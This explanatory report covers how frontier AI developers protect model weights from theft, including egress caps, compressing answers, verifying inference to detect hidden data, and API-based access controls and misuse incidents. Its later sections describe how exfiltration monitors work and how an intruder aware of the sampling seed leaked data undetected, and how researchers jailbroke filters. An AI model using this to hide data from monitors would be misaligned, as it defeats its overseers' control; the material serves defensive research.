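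Another participant defended the cloud companies by citing Amazon's Nitro system, which gives no Amazon employee, however senior, a way to log in and read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. Habryka answered that a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to a typical server rack could still obtain the weights. He added that Anthropic's own paper on confidential computing recommends measures that most data centres have not adopted. The attacks of October 2025 support his point about physical access, although the researchers did not test them on Nitro.

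The entrepreneur Max Hodak told Habryka that such a theft would be a felony and that the damage to Microsoft if it were caught would far exceed the gain. Habryka agreed that an attempt was unlikely, and estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would think one worth the risk within a year. He criticized Anthropic for promising more than it could deliver, but didn't consider its use of the clouds reckless.

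Habryka's reading of the wording is more convincing, since few readers would expect "insider" to include another company's staff. But the practical risk depends less on the definition than on how many people at each host can open a server unobserved, which outsiders cannot check. Three months later, Anthropic used the same definition of a sophisticated insider in its Risk Report, still without saying whether a host's employees count. It also described its earlier lists of required controls as too rigid, and now treats ASL-3 more as a level of protection than as a checklist.

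### How strong the defences are

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights lists 38 distinct attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. Some are purely technical, such as running unauthorised code or bypassing access controls. Others involve entering a building, tampering with supplies, or bribing or threatening an employee. If a developer blocks most of the 38, a capable attacker may switch to one of the others.

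RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out a detailed standard for the third level of RAND's five-level scale. The standard has 262 controls, adapted from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's general catalogue for information systems. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible for organised criminals and insiders. RAND designed the controls so that a company could phase them in over six to twelve months. A developer that began when the standard came out in August 2026 could therefore finish between February and August 2027, but it would still not be protected against a leading intelligence service.

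Anthropic first described its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and its February 2026 report lists ten notable controls. One limits outgoing data, and another requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. Most of the others make stolen passwords and accounts less useful. Staff must log in with a physical security key from an Anthropic-approved device, which can run only approved software. Anyone using the most powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Sensitive systems reject commands from outside approved networks, even if the credentials are valid, and a further rule prevents anyone from saving weights to cloud storage outside the company's control.

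These measures make remote theft much harder, but they do less against someone with physical access to the server, and the ten controls don't include confidential computing. Anthropic says its target excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who can exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers. It held the same position in August and added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. The August report lists the same ten controls, but Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that readers can't tell which six.

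Anthropic also expects protection to become harder, for three reasons that the same review summarises. As the company adds computing power from more providers, some with weaker security than others, attackers have more places to attack. AI is improving faster than defences are maturing, which helps attackers become more sophisticated. And as the company makes it harder to misuse or imitate its models through the API, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

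Outside assessments are not much more reassuring. According to Daily Sabah, a Financial Times report in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter, but Reuters could not verify the rating. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, also places frontier companies at roughly SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI and Anthropic, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

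Anthropic's statements fit the lower end of that rating. SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups, but Anthropic says it can't yet stop insiders with access to the systems that process its weights.

Rosen proposes isolating systems from outside networks, checking suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures all slow a company down, and a developer can't fully isolate servers that have to answer customers. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do far more and that the government should require them to. ProtoThema reports that Anthropic agreed more investment was needed to defend against state attackers and called for government and industry to work together. OpenAI said it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools.

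### Known thefts

There is no publicly confirmed case of an outsider breaking into a developer's systems and taking the weights of a frontier model. The best-known leaks, of Meta's first Llama model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, began with recipients to whom the developers had given copies.

Several intruders have gained access to things other than weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's API. The key let them use Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners, for about two weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of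 learning of it and that nobody reached the weights. Once the key stopped working, the contractors could no longer use the model and had only the answers they had saved.

The short public record of thefts is weak evidence that the weights are safe. A theft can go unnoticed, and an intelligence service that obtained a frontier model would have good reason to keep it secret. A developer that discovered a theft might also prefer not to tell its customers and investors.

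Representative Ro Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of their defences against such access. Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, and his district includes part of Silicon Valley. Alper reports that none of the companies immediately responded to requests for comment. Full answers would give Congress a list of failed attempts as well as any successful ones, but not of thefts the companies never noticed.

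## How limits on outgoing data make large weights harder to steal

A 500-word answer takes up about 3 kilobytes, so a 2 TB weights file is as large as about 670 million such answers. A developer can take advantage of this difference by setting an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. The limit can be high enough for the service to run normally but so low that an intruder who has taken over the servers may need months to get the file out.

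Ryan Greenblatt worked out the idea in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Most defences are meant to keep intruders out, but a cap on outgoing data can still work after an intruder controls every inference server, as long as separate equipment counts the data. Greenblatt suggested splitting the signal in the building's outgoing cable so that several independent devices could measure it, and choosing a cable that can physically carry data only at a low rate.

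He guessed that such a scheme had a 25 percent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building instead, and a 60 percent chance of at least being a useful line of defence. He wrote that he was not a security expert, and that much depended on traffic figures that only the developers had.

Anthropic adopted a cap on outgoing data in May 2025 but did not publish the rate. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the cap "preliminary" and more experimental than the company's other new controls, many of which followed established practice. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time to make an undetected theft very difficult, which implies they were not yet that low.

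Before Anthropic could set the cap, it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. This work had already made unusual traffic easier to spot. The company also described the cap as a step towards keeping weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, if that ever becomes necessary.

### The arithmetic of a cap

A simple formula gives the time an intruder would need:

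time to remove the weights = size of the weights ÷ (allowed outgoing rate × share an intruder could use unnoticed)

If outgoing data is capped at 1 Mbit/s, an intruder who could use the whole connection would need 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, to send out a 2 TB file (16 trillion bits). An intruder who could use only a tenth of it without being noticed would need about five years. The table gives the times for other caps and the number of 500-word answers each cap could carry in a day.

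| Cap | Answers per day | Intruder uses all of it | Intruder uses 10% | Intruder uses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 3.6 million | 185 days | 5 years | 51 years |
| 10 Mbit/s | 36 million | 19 days | 185 days | 5 years |
| 100 Mbit/s | 360 million | 44 hours | 19 days | 185 days |

Reducing the intruder's share of outgoing data slows theft as much as lowering the cap by the same factor. A developer who can't lower the cap tenfold without cutting off customers would get the same delay from monitoring that reduces the intruder's share tenfold.

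### When the service is busy

A cap of 1 Mbit/s would suit a small service, but the largest providers send out much more. A rough 2026 estimate puts OpenAI's output at about 1 TB of text a day, but an arithmetic error makes it too low. The estimate is based on traffic at OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to many different models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in late 2025. If half of those tokens were output, at 2 bytes each, OpenRouter's output was 1 TB a day, not the 250 GB given in the estimate. The estimate assumes that OpenAI produces about four times as much, which would be 4 TB a day. A similar calculation for Google gives around 7 TB a day in mid-2025, spread over an unknown number of data centres. Any of these figures could be wrong by a large factor, and traffic has grown since.

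A provider that sends 1 TB a day needs a cap of at least 93 Mbit/s, the average rate that takes. One that sends 4 TB a day needs a cap at least four times as high. Even at 93 Mbit/s, 2 TB could leave in two days.

An intruder who used the whole connection would leave no room for answers, so every request would fail and someone would notice within minutes, long before the two days needed to finish the theft. To avoid this, the intruder could use only the spare capacity, which depends on how much room the cap leaves for busy periods. Suppose a provider that averages 93 Mbit/s sets its cap at 200 Mbit/s to cope with peaks. On average 107 Mbit/s would be idle, and an intruder who used only that could remove 2 TB in under two days without delaying any answers. The provider therefore also has to detect and block traffic that doesn't correspond to customers' requests. Anthropic describes its cap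 as working together with this kind of detection.

Greenblatt had hoped for a stronger result. He argued that all the text a developer's best model ever produced might amount to less data than its weights, in which case a limit on outgoing data could be high enough to serve customers but too low to let the weights out. He started from a 2022 rule of thumb that training is most efficient with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A developer that expected its model to generate vastly more text than it was trained on would do better to spend the money on training a better model. The amount of text generated should therefore be roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

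For example, he imagined a future GPT-6 whose weights took up 100 TB and which wrote a short book for every person on Earth, 800 trillion tokens in total. With very strong compression, those books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

His traffic figure was reasonable. A provider generating 1 to 4 TB a day would produce about 90 to 360 trillion tokens in six months, though across all its models. But the weights have stayed at a few terabytes instead of 100, so a popular model's answers now add up to far more data than its weights. The stronger version of his idea suits models with few outside users, such as Anthropic's internal Model 2.

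### Time to notice

For a popular model, then, a cap mainly delays theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three speeds of theft. A fast theft is over before anyone can intervene. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives a security team a chance to detect and stop it. A slow one takes months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth having.

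Without a cap on outgoing data, a theft over a data centre's own connections would be fast. A cap limits the intruder to an intermediate speed at best. Good monitoring can make the theft slow, because an intruder who wants to stay hidden has to take less data each day.

Suppose the security team has a 1 percent chance per day of noticing an intruder (an invented figure). It would catch a two-day theft about 2 percent of the time and a 185-day theft about 84 percent of the time. The team doesn't have to notice on the first day, because half the weights don't make a usable model.

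The cap has to apply to the total data leaving all the places that hold the weights. Otherwise, an intruder who controlled many servers could take a different part from each while staying within each server's separate limit.

Even a slow theft may do harm. A rival company would gain little from a model that took two years to steal, but a government that wanted a particular ability might still find the model useful.

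### Compressing the answers

If the answers took up less space, the developer could lower the cap without turning customers away. Greenblatt proposed two linked data centres for this. The inner one holds the valuable model, which writes the answers. It compresses them before they leave. The outer one restores the text and sends it to customers. It holds only a weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate.

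The compression works because both sides run the same weaker model and so compute the same probabilities for the next token. The inner side needs to send only enough information to identify the actual token, which takes −log₂(p) bits for a token with probability p. If an answer begins "Thank you for your" and the weaker model gives "order" a probability of one half, that word takes 1 bit, while its five letters and a space would take 48 bits as ordinary text. A word with a probability of 99 percent takes about a hundredth of a bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

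*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) later measured how well this works. It reports that the common program gzip reduces most text to about 33 percent of its size, while compression with a language model reduces familiar kinds of text, such as Wikipedia, to about 10 percent. Adapting the small model to a subject, such as medicine or mathematics, roughly halved the size of compressed chatbot answers. Asking the large model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible brought them down to about 3 percent.

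The table applies these figures to a service that sends 1 TB a day, with the cap set exactly at the average traffic.

| Compression | Data sent per day | Time to remove 2 TB using the whole cap | Using 10% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 TB | 2 days | 20 days |
| gzip | 330 GB | 6 days | 2 months |
| With a language model | 100 GB | 20 days | 200 days |
| Brief rewrite, then compression | 30 GB | 67 days | 1.8 years |

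The last three rows may be too favourable by a factor of two. Compression results usually refer to ordinary text, which takes about 4 bytes per token, but the estimate of 1 TB a day already counts only 2 bytes per token.

Compression also has drawbacks. The provider has to run the weaker model on both sides for every answer. Customers also expect to see text appear as the model writes it, so Greenblatt suggested sending about ten tokens at a time and combining many customers' answers into one message. Rewriting also changes the text the customer receives. Rinberg and colleagues found no loss of quality on one coding test and one mathematics test, but someone who asked for a long explanation might not want a shorter one.

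Their most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. A large model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku tries again. Opus can run its own copy of Haiku to reproduce the questions, so only the ten answers have to leave the inner data centre. By comparison, a full Opus answer to a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, averages about 18,000 bits.

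On the easier tests, Haiku then solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that it had got wrong and a larger model had got right, and on the harder tests it solved 7 to 38 percent. But much of this improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. On a test of school mathematics, it fixed 23 percent of its errors when Opus answered the questions and 19 percent when Haiku answered them itself. On AIME, it did slightly better without Opus. The method is therefore far from replacing the large model's full answers, and customers would notice the difference.

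Greenblatt pointed out that the customer's prompt doesn't need to be sent out, because the outer data centre already has it, and that the model's intermediate reasoning can usually stay inside. If the system writes several drafts and picks the best, the others can stay inside too.

### Checking answers on a separate server

Compression lowers the cap in the formula, and checking the answers reduces how much of that cap an intruder can use. Someone who controls an inference server could hide data in answers that look normal. To detect this, Rinberg and colleagues propose having a second, better-protected server repeat a random sample of the work and compare the results.

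This is possible because a model's choices are only partly random. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the server draws one token according to those probabilities. Computers usually produce this kind of randomness from a starting number called a seed. The same prompt, weights and seed should therefore give the same answer every time, so the checking server can work out what the answer should have been.

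In practice the results differ slightly. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the total depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of requests a server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the server picks. The team sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95 percent of the points in the texts, all the responses that were identical up to that point continued with the same token. For a small Llama model on the team's own hardware, the figure was 99.8 percent.

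An intruder has to hide stolen data within these natural differences. A choice among n tokens that the checker would accept can carry at most log₂(n) bits, so an intruder can hide nothing where the checker would accept only one token, and at most 1 bit where it would accept two. An intruder free to choose any token in the model's vocabulary could hide about 16 bits in each one. Adding up the limits for every token gives the most data the whole answer can hide, whatever method the intruder uses.

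The team tested this on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B, the check left an intruder less than 0.5 percent of the original capacity, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. In the paper's example, stealing a 1 TB model through "1000Gb" of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. The one-day figure is correct only if "1000Gb" means 1,000 gigabytes. A thousand gigabits is 125 GB, so the theft would take eight days even without the check.

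The false-positive rate, the proportion of honest tokens that the check wrongly flags, is also uncertain. The paper's abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1 percent, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or 0.01 percent, a hundred times lower. If the errors were independent, an honest answer of 500 tokens would almost always contain at least one false flag at a rate of 1 percent, and would do so about one time in twenty at 0.01 percent. Even the lower rate would produce far too many flags for a service with millions of customers to investigate one by one.

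Checking a response takes less computing time than writing it, because a model can read a finished text all at once but has to write it token by token. The provider can also check just a sample of messages. If 1 percent of messages contained hidden data, a random sample of 460 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, though the provider might need to check many more messages to be sure that something was wrong.

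For the scheme to work, the provider must keep complete records that nobody can alter, and an intruder must not be able to predict which answers the provider will check or influence the random numbers. The checking server also needs its own copy of the weights, which adds another machine to guard. But it sends out little more than the results of its checks, so its cap on outgoing data can be extremely low. The paper recommends blocking any outgoing message that doesn't match a customer's request, and verifying the identity of the heaviest users. If a check raises suspicion, the provider can slow an account down or isolate a server while it investigates. The checks would also catch ordinary software faults, so they would be useful even if nobody tried to steal the weights.

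### The follow-up and its blind spots

The 2025 paper left open how to combine millions of small signals into a decision. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token that the earlier method classifies as dangerous. On honest traffic, the rule raised a false alarm in at least 98 percent of test runs of 250 responses each. It also never detected the less informed of the two simulated intruders.

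Their own monitor keeps a score that behaves like the money of a gambler betting that something is wrong. The score starts at 1. After each response, it rises if the response differs from the checker's version more than rounding usually explains, and otherwise it falls or stays the same. If the server is honest, the bets are fair or slightly unfavourable, so the score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, the level at which the monitor raises the alarm. The design allows another 0.5 percent for the risk of having misjudged what is normal, so the chance of any false alarm stays below 1 percent however long the monitor runs.

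They tested the monitor on four models with two kinds of simulated intruder. The first didn't know the seed, and the monitor caught it in every run, typically after 6 to 14 responses. The second knew the seed, which let it stay much closer to normal behaviour. On Qwen3-32B the monitor always caught this intruder at about 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 responses. On Qwen3-30B the monitor never caught it within 250 responses, even at 0.030 bits per token. The monitor raised no false alarms on honest traffic.

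Qwen3-30B is harder to monitor because its honest answers vary more from one run to the next. Like most of the largest open-weight models, it uses a mixture-of-experts design, and the monitor also did badly on the other model of this type, so this could be a serious weakness. However, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. A real monitor would see far more than 250 responses, but the extra responses would help only if the leak stands out from the variation that the monitor has learned to accept.

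Even the leaks the monitor missed were slow. At 0.030 bits per token, leaking 2 TB of weights would take more than 500 trillion tokens. A service that sends 4 TB of text a day would need about nine months to produce that many, even if an intruder controlled every answer.

The monitor also has to learn what is normal during a period when the provider knows the server has not been compromised. The provider has to repeat this after changing the software, and perhaps when customers begin to ask different kinds of questions. Providers change their software often, so this could be a considerable burden.

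### Smaller weights and marked copies

All these times depend on the size of the weights, which an attacker may be able to reduce by compressing them. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that weights can be compressed by a factor of 16 or more, far beyond usual practice, which could cut a theft from months to days. However, they tested the abilities of compressed models only at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

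A developer choosing a cap should therefore base it on the smallest size at which the model would still be useful to a thief. At 1 Mbit/s, a sixteenfold reduction in size would cut the transfer time from 185 days to less than 12. The factor of 16 applies to weights stored at 16 bits each, so a model that already uses 4 bits per weight would shrink less.

Brown and colleagues tried three defences. The first was to train a model so that its weights are harder to compress, but this raised the compressed size needed for a given accuracy by only 3 to 10 percent. The second, which Greenblatt had also suggested, was to regularly rearrange the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces taken at different times don't fit together. An intruder could easily undo this for a single layer, but restoring the whole model was much harder.

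They favoured the third, a forensic watermark, which is a hidden mark in the weights that identifies a particular copy. The courier firm from earlier could give one depot the weight a = 3.5001 and another a = 3.4999. Both depots would quote the same times to the nearest minute, but if a rival had 3.5001, the firm would know which depot had leaked it.

The real version makes small changes to many randomly chosen weights in one layer. These changes store 128 bits that record when and where the developer made the copy, with some redundancy in case some are damaged. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one accelerator. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the stored bits had changed, and the team could still recover the whole record. The team didn't test whether someone could remove the mark on purpose.

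A watermark doesn't slow a theft, and the developer can read it only after obtaining the stolen weights. It would be most useful if a thief published the model or the police seized a copy. If a spy agency kept the model on its own computers, the developer would have nothing to examine. But a watermark adds almost no expense, and a developer with copies at dozens of sites could use it to identify which site to investigate.

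### Where a cap does little

Caps on outgoing data suit text much better than images or video. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who reads ten pages of a model's text a day receives about 30 kilobytes. One image adds 1.5 megabytes, half an hour of speech about 29 megabytes, and half an hour of video more than a gigabyte. Fewer than 2,000 people watching that much video would together receive as much data as a 2-terabyte weights file contains.

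A provider can partly solve this by putting the language model on separate machines from the systems that produce images and speech. The link between them then only has to carry text, so it can have a low cap. The video model's weights would still sit behind a connection fast enough for someone to steal them.

Researchers move training data, results and checkpoints between machines in research clusters all day, and a 14 TB checkpoint would take three and a half years to send at 1 Mbit/s. The developer also has to send new weights from central storage to every site that will run them, so the storage system can't have a low cap on everything it sends. Exceptions for approved destinations let these transfers through, but each one gives an intruder another possible route for stealing the weights. In May 2025 Anthropic said that one of its next tasks was to reduce the exceptions to its security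 controls.

Greenblatt proposed that researchers work on servers next to the data centre, with fast connections to the model but a strict cap on anything leaving the site. For many kinds of research, the data never needs to leave the site. He also suggested carrying finished weights to the inference data centre by hand, much as OpenAI later did at Los Alamos.

A network cap won't stop a thief from carrying out a drive by hand. Greenblatt imagined a data centre with thick concrete walls and a single entrance, where guards scan everyone who leaves and staff work in groups that watch one another. He thought forcing thieves to attempt a physical theft would be a big improvement, since they would have to send someone to the building or recruit an insider. A company that rents space in dozens of other companies' data centres is far from having this kind of building.

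Finally, a cap protects the weights only because they are large. Passwords, customers' prompts and the main ideas behind a training method are small enough to be sent out within seconds under any cap that a working service could use. The check on answers doesn't prevent this either. At 0.030 bits per token, the rate that escaped the monitor on Qwen3-30B, a 32-byte encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens to send, or about a dozen 500-word answers. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt it. Developers therefore have to protect the keys in other ways, such as keeping them in sealed hardware modules and replacing them regularly.

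## How an API lets people use a model without holding it

Customers who use a model through an API need only a few kilobytes of text per answer and no part of the weights, so the provider can cap the data leaving its machines. Every request also passes the provider's checks before it reaches the model.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a programmer at a company wants to know why her program crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe. Her computer sends the question and a page of code to the provider, along with an API key, a long secret string that identifies her company's account. Providers differ in how they handle the request, but the steps usually come in much the same order.

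A server looks up the key and checks that the account is active, may use the model she asked for, and has allowance left. If a check fails, she gets an error message and the request never reaches the model.

An input filter then examines the question. The filter is usually a classifier, a separate AI model that sorts text into categories such as harmless and suspicious. Her question is borderline because a crash caused by an apostrophe can signal a security hole, which she may want to fix and someone else might want to exploit. A provider can refuse a suspicious request or send it to another model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user.

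If the question passes, it goes to an inference server, where the model writes the answer one token at a time. An output filter checks the text as it appears. In an October 2024 plan that Anthropic (2026) still has on its policy page, this filter is a classifier that updates its score with each new token. The customer can therefore start reading straight away, and the provider can stop an answer partway through.

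The provider also records the exchange so it can run slower, more thorough checks later. The answer goes back to the programmer, usually with a count of the tokens used, for billing. The weights, the intermediate results from the model's layers and the filters' scores all stay on the server. She may see only a summary of the model's reasoning. Nothing she receives would let her run the model herself, retrain it or switch off its filters.

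### Many users, one loaded copy

While the model works on her question, the same copy of the weights is producing answers for other customers. To write a token, the accelerators have to fetch billions of weights from their memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. A chip can apply each fetched weight to many requests before fetching the next one. Similarly, a clerk at the courier firm with 40 trips to estimate can look up a = 3.5 once and multiply it by all 40 distances.

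A server can process many users' requests together, which engineers call batching. This works because requests don't change the weights, and the server keeps each conversation's intermediate results separate. A mixture-of-experts model gains less from a small batch because different requests use different experts, but a busy service has enough requests to keep most experts in use.

Sharing can also make a model cheap to use even if it is too large for most of its users to run, because nobody pays for idle machines. At Runpod's prices, 16 accelerators would cost about $3,500 a day. Someone who wanted ten 500-word answers a day from Kimi K3 would use them for about a minute a day, at the speed vLLM measured for a single user. The same ten answers would cost about 10 cents at Moonshot's API price.

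### From GPT-3 to structured access

OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API in June 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, or about 350 GB of weights at 16 bits each. OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Sales would help pay for its research. Few organisations other than large companies could have afforded to run the model themselves, but smaller ones could use an API. OpenAI could also respond to misuse more easily, because it could change who had access, which it could not do once the weights were published. The API served both OpenAI's finances and its safety aims, so the choice alone doesn't show which mattered more.

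Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, gave the general approach its name in *Structured access* (2022). The developer lets people interact with an AI system without giving them the software. The aim is to stop dangerous abilities from spreading while still letting people use the safe ones.

Shevlane argued that the developer has to restrict how people use the system and prevent them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to escape those restrictions. A licence for downloadable weights can forbid a particular use, but it can't physically stop a holder from retraining the model. He therefore thought structured access worked best when the model ran in the cloud.

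### Different access to the same weights

A provider can also give different customers different access without making another version of the file. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together in June 2026. They have the same weights and price ($10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens) but different filters and access rules. The table shows the arrangement Anthropic announced at launch.

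| Access | Who could have it | Cybersecurity filters | Biology and chemistry filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Any customer | On | On |
| Mythos 5 | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Off | On |
| Planned biology programme | A small number of life-science researchers | On | Off |

Anthropic said that more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions triggered no switch to the weaker model, Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5. Switching flagged requests to Opus 4.8 works as a safeguard only if that model can't do much damage. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete those requests.

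With this system, Anthropic can give a laboratory access to the model's biological abilities by changing the settings on the laboratory's account, and can change them back if something goes wrong. It could not withdraw access this way if the laboratory had the weights.

### The powers a provider keeps

Most of a provider's other controls depend on knowing who is sending a request. An API key identifies an account, not a person, so a provider that wants to know more has to ask for documents or investigate the customer. In 2025, Anthropic described how organisations could earn exemptions from some of its filters. It checks that an organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the rules, and it continues to monitor those it exempts. It checks ordinary customers much less closely. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes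 users who got round Anthropic's regional blocks.

Rate limits cap the number of requests or tokens an account can use in a given time, and the provider rejects requests beyond the cap. This divides scarce accelerators among customers and slows down anyone trying to automate misuse. Someone who can open hundreds of accounts can get around a rate limit, so its effectiveness depends on the provider's identity checks.

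A blocking classifier learns from examples. Anthropic trained the classifiers it introduced in 2025 by first describing forbidden uses, clearly harmless uses, and acceptable uses that resemble forbidden ones. It then generated sample conversations of each kind and taught the classifiers to block only the forbidden kind. For Fable 5, it deliberately made the classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless. This safety margin makes them harder to defeat with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get round a model's safeguards, because a jailbreak that barely gets past them is likely to obtain only harmless material.

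Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's filters before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic doubts that any developer can completely rule out universal jailbreaks.

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. A company's IT staff might ask a model to list the company's mail servers or copy the design of its login page. But someone who makes both requests from one account and then asks for help registering a similar web address may be preparing to steal passwords. To look for such patterns, Anthropic requires all traffic on its Mythos-class models to be stored for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company has used this method to catch several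 thieves who were using a customer's account or key to attack that customer.

A provider that finds misuse can suspend the account, and the account's next request then fails at the first check. Anthropic's terms for schools let it end a customer's access at its sole discretion if it believes there is misuse.

The provider can also repair a fault for everyone at once. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters, and in one case to write code that exploited one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers didn't have to install anything. If they had held copies of the weights, each would have had to decide whether to use the new classifier.

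The provider's most drastic power is to withdraw a model altogether. The US government responded to the Amazon findings with an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its best public model, less than five hours after the US government ordered it to suspend access. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, quotes the company as saying that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. Willison had a program sending the model the word "hi" about once a minute. The program got its last reply shortly before 10 pm and an error message recommending Opus 4.8 a minute later.

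### Misuse that Anthropic has stopped

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until they could no longer detect it.

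The biological cases show how hard it can be to judge a user's intentions. Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) describes a request for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request. The research, proposed for a military research institute, could have contributed to better vaccines or made the virus more dangerous. Over 30 days, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity, but could not be sure that any of the people involved intended harm.

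These cases show that Anthropic uses its powers, but not how much misuse it misses. It chose the most notable cases it had found. Some of the attackers had done serious damage before it stopped them. The Russian-linked group had taken more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority, and a criminal group had used a stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Suspending the accounts made further attacks harder but didn't recover the stolen data.

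### When the controls failed

The contractors who obtained an API key in April 2026 passed the account check because the key was genuine. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that they reached Mythos Preview without its blocking filters for biology, and that Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip. The route had been open for several weeks but led to Mythos Preview for only part of that time.

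Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, appears to describe the same incident. A group that included a contractor used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

A larger failure went unnoticed from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic pays outside companies to supply people who talk to its models and rate the models' answers. During those months, about 50,000 of these contractors had around 133 million exchanges with models whose biological filters were off. A setting meant only for internal use had disabled both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged, so nothing reached the people who review suspicious requests.

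The outside companies had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic acknowledged that someone with harmful intentions could probably have got a job with one of those companies. To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review what people had written in the stored conversations. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests, which left 62.

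Staff read those 62 and a sample of the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes. The search relied on one model's judgement, so it may have missed a user who disguised the subject carefully. Anthropic now thought it more likely that it had similar faults it didn't know about.

Nobody took any weights in either incident, so Anthropic could still cut off access, which limited the damage. A thief with the weights of Mythos Preview could have kept running it without filters for years. If the answers in the 133 million exchanges averaged 500 words, they came to about 400 GB, a fifth of the size of a 2 TB weights file. Someone could use that text to train another model, but no amount of it would give them a copy of the original.

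Cutting off someone's access can't undo harm from answers they have already read. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the missing filters increased the risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and developing a biological weapon would take help over several weeks. This argument is weaker for hacking, where a single answer with a working exploit could be enough.

### What users give up

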